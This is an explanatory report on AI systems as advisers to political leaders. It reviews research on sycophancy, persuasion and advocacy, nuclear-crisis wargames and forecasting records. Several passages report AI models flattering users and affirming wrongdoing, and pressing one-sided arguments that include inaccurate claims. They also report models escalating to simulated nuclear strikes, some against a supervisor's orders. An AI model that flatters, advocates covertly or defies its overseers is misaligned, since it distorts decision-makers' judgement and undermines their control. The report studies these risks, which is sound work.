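An AI can be sycophantic even when it contradicts what a user says. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming people's actions, perspectives or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a chatbot can flatter them by replying that they did what was right for them. A leader with second thoughts about a drastic order could get the same kind of reassurance, which would remove a doubt that might have stopped the order.

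### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers, such as which of two replies they prefer or whether they click thumbs up or thumbs down. The developers turn these judgements into a score, called a reward, and adjust the model to produce higher-scoring answers.

The people judging the answers are in the position of Prendergast's manager. When they cannot check an answer, their approval depends partly on whether it matches what they already thought. If users hold a mistaken view and recognise a correction as right only 40 per cent of the time, they will approve of agreement more often than correction. Training that maximised approval alone would then push the model towards agreeing every time, not just 60 per cent of the time, even if the model had no wish to please.

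A chatbot also gets a much clearer hint than most subordinates do, because users often state their opinion in the question. This puts the chatbot near the bottom row of the table.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said "It glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise), according to TIME. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Withdrawing the update did not remove milder sycophancy, which is harder to notice.

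### Why a leader's caution misses it

People grow suspicious of advice that is far from their own view, but sycophantic advice stays close to it. If a leader asks a sycophantic AI system about a drastic idea they already have, it gives them supporting arguments and nothing in the reply seems surprising. Near-agreement can also make the leader more confident, as it did the students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments. Cherwell's minute on bombing gave Churchill figures for a policy he already favoured, but Cherwell at least had a critic in Tizard.

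As before, an endorsement from an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose the adviser is sycophantic and endorses 95 per cent of the leader's sound plans and 80 per cent of the unsound ones. The chance after an endorsement is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent.

A leader who needs to be 75 per cent sure, and who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the reliable one, will adopt a plan that is barely more likely than not to be sound. An objection from the sycophantic adviser would be worth heeding, because it would cut the chance that the plan is sound to 20 per cent. Like a dove's call for force, it runs against the adviser's known leaning. But the adviser would object to only one unsound plan in five.

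Sycophancy can also cause a leader to reject good advice. If a scientist brings a sound but unwelcome proposal and the leader asks an AI system about it in a doubtful tone, the system may supply more reasons to reject it.

### How often models affirm their users

Cheng and her colleagues published an expanded version of their preprint in *Science* in March 2026, under the same title. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of messages:

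- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 per cent more than people did. The human rate was 39 per cent.
- They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those authors in 51 per cent of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

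The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is impossible to calculate. The rates also leave out every answer that neither clearly endorsed nor rejected the action. The models were lenient when they took a clear side, but the median model did so on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

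Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect them. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most people thought their side was wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirmation.

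Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In one experiment, which was not in the 2025 preprint, researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI system trusted the source less, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labelling a briefing as machine-written may therefore do little to protect a leader from sycophancy.

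All these experiments compared affirmation with criticism. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition because, they explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that flattering and critical advisers have different effects, but not whether someone who consults an ordinary chatbot ends up with worse judgement than someone who consults nobody.

### An experiment in which a sycophantic model moderated choices

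*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who consulted nobody. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, forecasting a company's earnings, or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants read each task and said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

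The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning and 38 per cent opposed it. It also tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap should grow. The gap was about 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, because both groups moved towards the middle. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and significantly in ten. It grew with marginal significance in one, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

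| | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Change in the gap, compared with no chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03 (no clear effect) |

The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of the ordinary chatbot's benefit, but it did not drive people further apart than deciding alone did. So sycophancy influenced choices, but the information in the ordinary chatbot's answers outweighed it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who lean towards an option have usually overlooked some of the reasons against it, so opposing arguments can matter a great deal even when they are in the minority. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so it is unlikely that people moved towards the middle just by choosing more randomly.

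Random mistakes may explain a small part of the result, though. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and mistakes alone tend to bring opposing groups closer together on such questions. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' stated certainty, the gap shrank by 0.13 instead of about 0.21. This matters for leaders because they often have to make yes-or-no decisions.

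Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

### Can both results be right?

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one and found that flattery made people surer of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with a more flattering one and found that the extra flattery kept people closer to their first leaning, which is consistent with the first result. Only Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that received no advice, so only their experiment helps answer whether to consult an ordinary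 chatbot at all.

The subject matter also differed. A quarrel with a friend involves people's view of themselves, but most people do not feel personally judged by a question about fuel costs. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where identity or pride is at stake.

They also found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people preferred affirmation. Perhaps people like being agreed with up to a point, and existing models are already near it.

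The arguments in an answer seem to matter more than its tone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, slanted information had a strong effect and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. A leader who watches for compliments will therefore miss the more dangerous kind of sycophancy, a sober list of reasons that omits most of the objections.

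People do not reliably notice sycophancy either. Bo and colleagues had 24 novice students fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one built to endorse their misconceptions and one built to correct them. The students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot, yet 71 per cent noticed no difference, and the students rated the two as equally helpful. The sample is small, but the result may also apply to heads of government, who are novices when they ask about subjects such as weapons physics.

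Noticing sycophancy may not help much. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the groups, so this greater trust did not give the chatbots more influence over what people gave.

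### Would leaders respond in the same way?

No experiment described here involved a head of government. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had met each problem a few minutes earlier, had a few dollars at stake and would never have to defend their choice in public. A leader may have held a drastic idea for years and tied their reputation to it, as Reagan did with missile defence. That situation is closer to the quarrels Cheng and colleagues studied, where affirmation made people more certain that they were right.

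Averages can also hide how chatbots treat people with extreme views. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok using invented users with different politics, found that the chatbots pandered most to those with extreme views. The pandering began early in the conversation and sometimes went as far as encouraging real-world action. If the same holds for strategy, chatbots may give balanced help to leaders with ordinary ideas but encourage those with extreme ones. But the audit measured only what the chatbots wrote, and real people might not have followed it.

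Senior people also already hear less disagreement than others. TechTarget says that employees hold back their concerns from company executives, and that the wording of a question can bias a chatbot's answer. For example, an executive who asks a chatbot to explain why selling a division is correct has included the conclusion in the question.

A mildly sycophantic chatbot could also be more useful to leaders because the people around them seldom dissent. Eisenhower heard no opponents at the clean-bomb meeting, and he would have been better informed if 38 per cent of the arguments had been against the idea. But a leader who used the same chatbot in place of an honest critic would be worse off.

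Sycophancy also varies between models. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reports how GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet responded to flawed instructions from managers. Some challenged the faulty assumptions and others went along with them. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, although about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. They found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. These comparisons cover models available up to early 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

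Military writers and scholars of leadership have begun to warn about the problem. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports on an article of 9 June in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article argued that the dangers of sycophancy in military use "far exceed those in daily life", because AI systems could distort assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm choices that commanders had already made. This would lead to more miscalculation on the battlefield and in strategy. China's government has repeatedly said that AI should not replace human decisions in battle, but that rule offers little protection against sycophancy, which distorts the judgement of the human who decides.

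In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, published in TIME in November, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warned that AI may amplify leaders' biases by handing back their assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Cheng and colleagues' findings support the point about authority. Their participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who thought an adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its flattery. Neither warning cites a case in which sycophancy changed a leader's decision. The danger is plausible, but Conlon and Schwardmann's results are a reason not to assume it is the usual outcome.

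### What a leader can learn from tilted advice

Egorov and Sonin (2026) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* that a leader who knows an AI system is sycophantic can only partly correct for it. In their model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact. Its objective is partly to be accurate and partly to make the user feel well off, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

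Users who underestimate how far an AI adviser tilts its advice towards their views mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences shape their beliefs about facts. The beliefs of users with different preferences then move apart and can become more extreme. Users who understand the tilt can correct for the predictable part and are not misled in this way, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser because the tilted advice also depends less on the facts.

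A leader who corrects for an AI system's tilt still cannot recover the information lost to it. Suppose a leader hopes that a strike would succeed and thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The AI system works out the correct answer but does not always report it. It always predicts success when the strike would succeed, but it also predicts success 60 per cent of the time when the strike would fail. A leader who trusts it completely becomes certain of success after a favourable answer. A leader who knows about the tilt puts the chance at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 per cent. That estimate is correct, but the leader still cannot tell whether a particular favourable answer is true, whereas an honest system's answer would have made the outcome certain.

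Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed users receive more informative and less tilted advice. This puts leaders at a disadvantage, since they consult advisers mainly on subjects they do not know. Egorov and Sonin further find that distortion matters most when what users want to be true differs from what they believe. The AI gains little by tilting its advice to someone who already believes what he or she hopes. A president who wants a quick victory but suspects that the plan will fail is in more danger, because the tilt works against the suspicion. This differs from the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which people who are already convinced are most at risk.

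Users' greater sophistication can help them interpret the advice but make the advice itself worse. This could happen if users discount good news, because the system would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect, much as the hawkish adviser did when the leader subtracted a known bias.

Egorov and Sonin also show that researchers can measure how far an AI system's advice follows the facts by separately varying what the user claims to want and what the user claims to believe. This helps because researchers usually can't change the facts to see whether the advice changes with them. For example, a president's staff could ask an AI four times whether a blockade would make a rival back down, presenting the user as either hoping for or dreading that outcome, and as either expecting or doubting it, in each combination.

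It makes sense to separate a user's hopes from their beliefs, because an honest adviser could reasonably treat a well-informed user's belief as evidence, whereas a hope is not evidence about whether a blockade would work. If the adviser's estimate of the chance of success rises from 50 to 70 per cent when only the user's hope changes, the extra 20 points are sycophancy.

The staff would need to ask in separate conversations, without revealing whom they work for, or the system could infer the president's real wishes. The test also measures only how the advice changes with the user. A system that recommended a blockade in all four conversations would show no sycophancy, but it could still be wrong or be promoting a course of its own.

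## Advocacy: what AI models recommend in international crises and how well they persuade

An AI system has a leaning if it tends to recommend one kind of course across many cases, as hawkish and dovish human advisers do. It advocates when it presses one course and selects arguments that support it. A system that recommends a blockade regardless of what the president hopes to hear isn't flattering the president, but it may have a leaning. If it adds that the navy is short of ships, the president can still see the case against a blockade. If it omits the shortage, or recommends the blockade again after the president has rejected it, it has become an advocate.

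Researchers have mostly studied what models recommend separately from how well they persuade. Crisis simulations and questionnaires measure a model's leanings, while persuasion experiments measure how well it persuades people when told to argue a case. Neither kind of test measures whether a model with a strong leaning would press it skilfully without being asked, which would worry a leader more than the leaning or the skill alone. There is also little research to draw on. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts of papers since 2018, and found only 12 papers that directly evaluate AI for foreign policy.

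### AI models as heads of state

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, govern imaginary countries. In each run, eight copies of the same model each governed one country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models escalated early on, in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one whose developer had not trained it on people's judgements of its answers. Such training, which encourages sycophancy, may therefore also restrain violence, though one model is weak evidence.

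The problem persisted in later models. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2025 and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War rivals. Every turn, both models announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

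One figure from this study, 95 per cent, has caused confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the university's press release, applies it to nuclear threats, to nuclear signalling and to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's paper contains two separate counts that both come to 20 games out of 21:

- In 20 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In the remaining game only one side did.
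- In 20 games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher rung of the ladder. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

The second count overstates how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities. Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. That leaves at least 17 games with a nuclear strike, or about 80 per cent.

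Both counts are of whole games, and a single choice by either side was enough to include a game in the second. Games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. Payne's tables imply that the models chose limited nuclear use or a more severe option in roughly 4 to 11 per cent of individual decisions, which is still high for nuclear use but far below 95 per cent.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
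|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching a threat to cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games reaching all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (both by accident) |
| Wins over other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins over other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Claude escalated steadily but never went beyond threatening cities. Gemini was erratic and was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme action it had chosen.

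GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. It reached limited nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In one of those eight, a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then carried out a tactical strike and won.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne's scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways. In one scenario with a deadline, Payne told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, Payne told them that "all options must be considered".

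The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw the results every turn. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Payne finds this alarming, but in this game a concession would usually have meant losing more territory.

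When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle and upper parts of the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. This may matter to someone choosing an adviser, because it shows that a model's reliability when the stakes are low can be a poor guide to its conduct when they are high. It does not show that Claude would deceive a leader it was advising, since it was deceiving an enemy in a game that allowed bluffing.

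### What models recommend

In Payne's simulation, the models gave orders and nobody could overrule them. An adviser, by contrast, serves someone who bears the responsibility and can ask for alternatives. The simulation therefore shows how the models reason when they have to win, but it doesn't show what they would tell a president who asked for help. Its results could still apply if the president described the crisis as now or never, because the model would then be given the same framing.

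In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for recommendations in 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions. The models differed most on escalation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington research institute behind the project, reports in its guide, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, that when the only options were to use force or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and the small model Llama 3.1 8B about 45 per cent.

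The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all seven models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. Three of the seven recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States and Britain, and none did so for Russia, China or India. The pattern largely held when Jensen and colleagues compared only scenarios that all five of these countries shared. They suspect that the pattern comes from the models' training text, but they could not test this.

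In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers tested eight newer models on nuclear questions. They used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. One of the models was GPT-5.2, which had also played in Payne's games. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

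For some of the questions, the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes in GPT-5.2's recommendations by 4.2 percentage points, a small change compared with how much its behaviour changed in Payne's deadline games. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove that a model is more cautious as an adviser than as a leader, but they do show that its behaviour as a simulated leader is a bad basis for predicting its advice.

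The pattern across countries also differed. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes most often to North Korea, in 31 per cent of answers, and least often to the United States, in 10 per cent. This need not contradict the earlier finding. The 2025 questions mostly concerned conventional force, which the United States has in abundance, while a weaker country may rely on nuclear threats to make up for a weaker army, as some countries' official doctrines do. A difference between countries is therefore not necessarily a bias, and neither test had correct answers that could show whether it was.

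Neither test included human experts, so the tests don't show whether the models are more hawkish than the advisers they might replace. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models responded more aggressively than national security experts to a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models are now old.

The models often changed their answers, which is perhaps the most practical finding. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions in the 2026 test. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An aide who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and can then show the president only that answer. The president would see what looked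 like a machine's impartial view, although the aide was the one advocating it.

### Changing a model's leaning

Elbaum and Panter tried two simple ways to make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

The first method was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. The second was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and stopped nuclear attacks. Telling it to balance objectives against risks cut the score by 28 per cent. Both worked better than adding a short summary of research on escalation, which cut the score by 8 per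 cent.

A lower temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps when its extreme recommendations are rare accidents, but it does not remove a persistent bias. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues ran several of their models at a temperature of 0 and still found large differences between them.

The instructions have a different drawback, which is that they may reduce escalation without improving the advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Telling a model to consider de-escalation resembles replacing a hawkish adviser with a dovish one, which screens out good proposals to use force as well as bad ones. The change takes one sentence, and whoever writes it influences every later recommendation, perhaps without the leader knowing the sentence exists.

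### How well models persuade

An adviser's leaning does little harm if the adviser persuades nobody. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how persuasive AI models are in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue.

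On average, these conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Reading a 200-word message from the same model moved people by about 7 points, so conversation increased the effect but was not necessary for it.

Models persuaded best when they supplied many facts. Instructing them to do so raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, whereas giving them information about the person they were talking to added less than 1 point. But their claims were less accurate under this instruction. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

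| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The last two rows imply about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind. But the inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People responded to the amount of evidence, and accuracy fell as the amount grew. A leader who notices an AI system's mistake may therefore still be swayed by the 20 other claims around it.

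A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who argue professionally or competitively. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

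Speed and volume explain most of that lead. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did about as well as the coached debaters. A leader who insists on short answers would therefore still be dealing with an AI as persuasive as a champion debater.

Sycophancy strengthens a leader's existing view, but advocacy can overturn it. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The advice-taking experiments gave people only numbers, but these conversations gave them reasons, and many reasons together can apparently move people far from their first view.

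It is less clear whether persuasion changes what people do. In another of the 2026 experiments, AI systems raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. The chatbots in the experiment by Maier and colleagues had no such effect. The difference may be that the fundraising systems had instructions to get a donation. Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether the advice came from a human or an AI system.

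Most of these participants were members of the British public discussing domestic policy, with no staff to check the claims and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The AI systems' lead over humans was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). A leader who consults a technical adviser is usually among those who know less.

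### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including when the user will dislike the answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should say when a course of action looks mistaken and then respect the decision of the person in charge. It should also be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could together have a large effect on society.

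OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In earlier editions, OpenAI instructed models not to flatter users, change factual answers to suit a user's opinion, or steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda.

These rules let a model say which way it leans but forbid most advocacy. A model that followed them would tell a president that a blockade looked unwise, give its reasons and the best opposing arguments, and then help plan the blockade if the president went ahead. But models do not always comply. The companies' models were sycophantic in the experiments of 2025 and 2026 despite such rules. A government can also add its own instructions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to turn ordinary chatbots into advocates.

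### Should an AI adviser argue or lay out options?

The reason to have advisers argue for a recommendation is that a leader can't challenge one that nobody has made. Whoever writes a list of options can steer the choice while appearing neutral, as Kissinger's departments did. The list can also steer AI models. In the 2025 benchmark, every model recommended a high level of intervention less often when the list included a middle course. If a system names and defends its preferred option, the leader at least knows which one it favors.

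However, an AI system can persuade people whether or not it is right. Suppose a president thinks a plan has a 50 per cent chance of being sound and will adopt it only at 60 per cent. An advocate that can raise the president's estimate by 12 percentage points for any plan, good or bad, will get every such plan adopted without helping the president tell which ones are sound. A human advocate has the same incentive to win approval regardless of a plan's merits, but usually writes more slowly and faces a rival who can answer at the same pace.

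The risk grows when many governments use the same few models. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that share a supplier could all fail in the same way at once. They want evaluators to reward systems that set out trade-offs and preserve uncertainty instead of forcing a single answer.

How an AI system should advise a leader depends partly on the question. If the question is factual, such as whether the navy has enough ships, the system should state the answer plainly even when it is unwelcome, because presenting a settled fact as open to debate would mislead. But nobody has given the system authority to decide what to do about a shortage, so the leader is better served by seeing the options and the objections to each before asking for a recommendation.

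However, the list should leave room for other options. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their 2026 questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, where the original options were only to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions, much as Fermi and Rabi had in 1949.

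## Do the checks on human advisers work on AI advisers?

Governments have had decades to learn how to test drastic proposals from scientists, and the same methods might work on AI systems. The argument that they will has four steps:

1. Leaders give little weight to drastic advice unless something else supports it.
2. That support comes from the adviser's track record, from a second source, and from separating technical claims from political ones.
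3. Leaders will apply the same checks to AI systems.
4. Leaders will therefore rarely adopt unsound drastic advice from an AI system.

### Will leaders resist a machine's advice?

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that no political leader would blindly follow an AI system's advice on nuclear weapons against their own judgement, because politicians seldom lack self-confidence. The experiments on power and advice-taking support him on that point. He also cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch. These rules cover who makes the decision but don't address whose arguments that person has listened to.

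A leader's own judgement also doesn't protect against a drastic proposal they already like, such as the bombing campaign that Cherwell's figures supported. Leaders can accept even unwelcome advice if it comes with enough reasons. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems won over nearly half of the people who were initially opposed.

Leaders resist extreme recommendations less when they are short of time. Singer warns that they tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. An AI system that answers in seconds will often supply the first idea.

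### What a forecasting record is worth

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to make forecasts. In summer 2026 the professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the 2026 contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July from a different test, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

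A leader therefore has good reason to consult an AI system on whether a rival will call up its reserves by the end of next month. The record is weaker evidence that the system can predict whether a blockade would make the rival back down over the next five years. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the results. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but it is right about the questions. A typical question this spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

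The contests also score predictions of what will happen, but a leader needs to know what would happen if they took a certain step. If the leader decides against a strike, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

Drastic recommendations are too rare to build up a record of their own, and no government tries them out just to test an adviser. For good evidence that an adviser's drastic proposals are wrong less than one time in ten, a leader would need to see about 29 successes and no failures. An adviser who was wrong exactly one time in ten would still have about a 5 per cent chance of being right 29 times in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

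Human advisers have the same problem, and most have no scored forecasts. Teller had none on X-ray lasers when he went to see Reagan. An AI system can at least answer thousands of scored questions before a crisis begins, though its record may no longer apply once the developer replaces it with a new version.

Strategy also requires judgement, which is harder to score than forecasts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of those two, and none met Epoch's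 standard for employees. A good forecasting record is therefore fair evidence for the parts of a strategic recommendation that somebody could check within months, but weak evidence for the judgement that combines them.

### Why a second model is a poor second source

A leader who doubts one AI system can easily ask another, but the second may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of test results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first collection and 60 per cent in the second, at least about twice the baseline rates. More accurate models made more similar errors, so a leader may get less independent advice from the two best models than from a weaker pair.

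A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose two models each get half of a set of hard questions right. They must then both be right exactly as often as they are both wrong. If they share the same wrong answer in a fraction *s* of the cases where both are wrong, the chance that an answer they agree on is correct is

1 / (1 + *s*).

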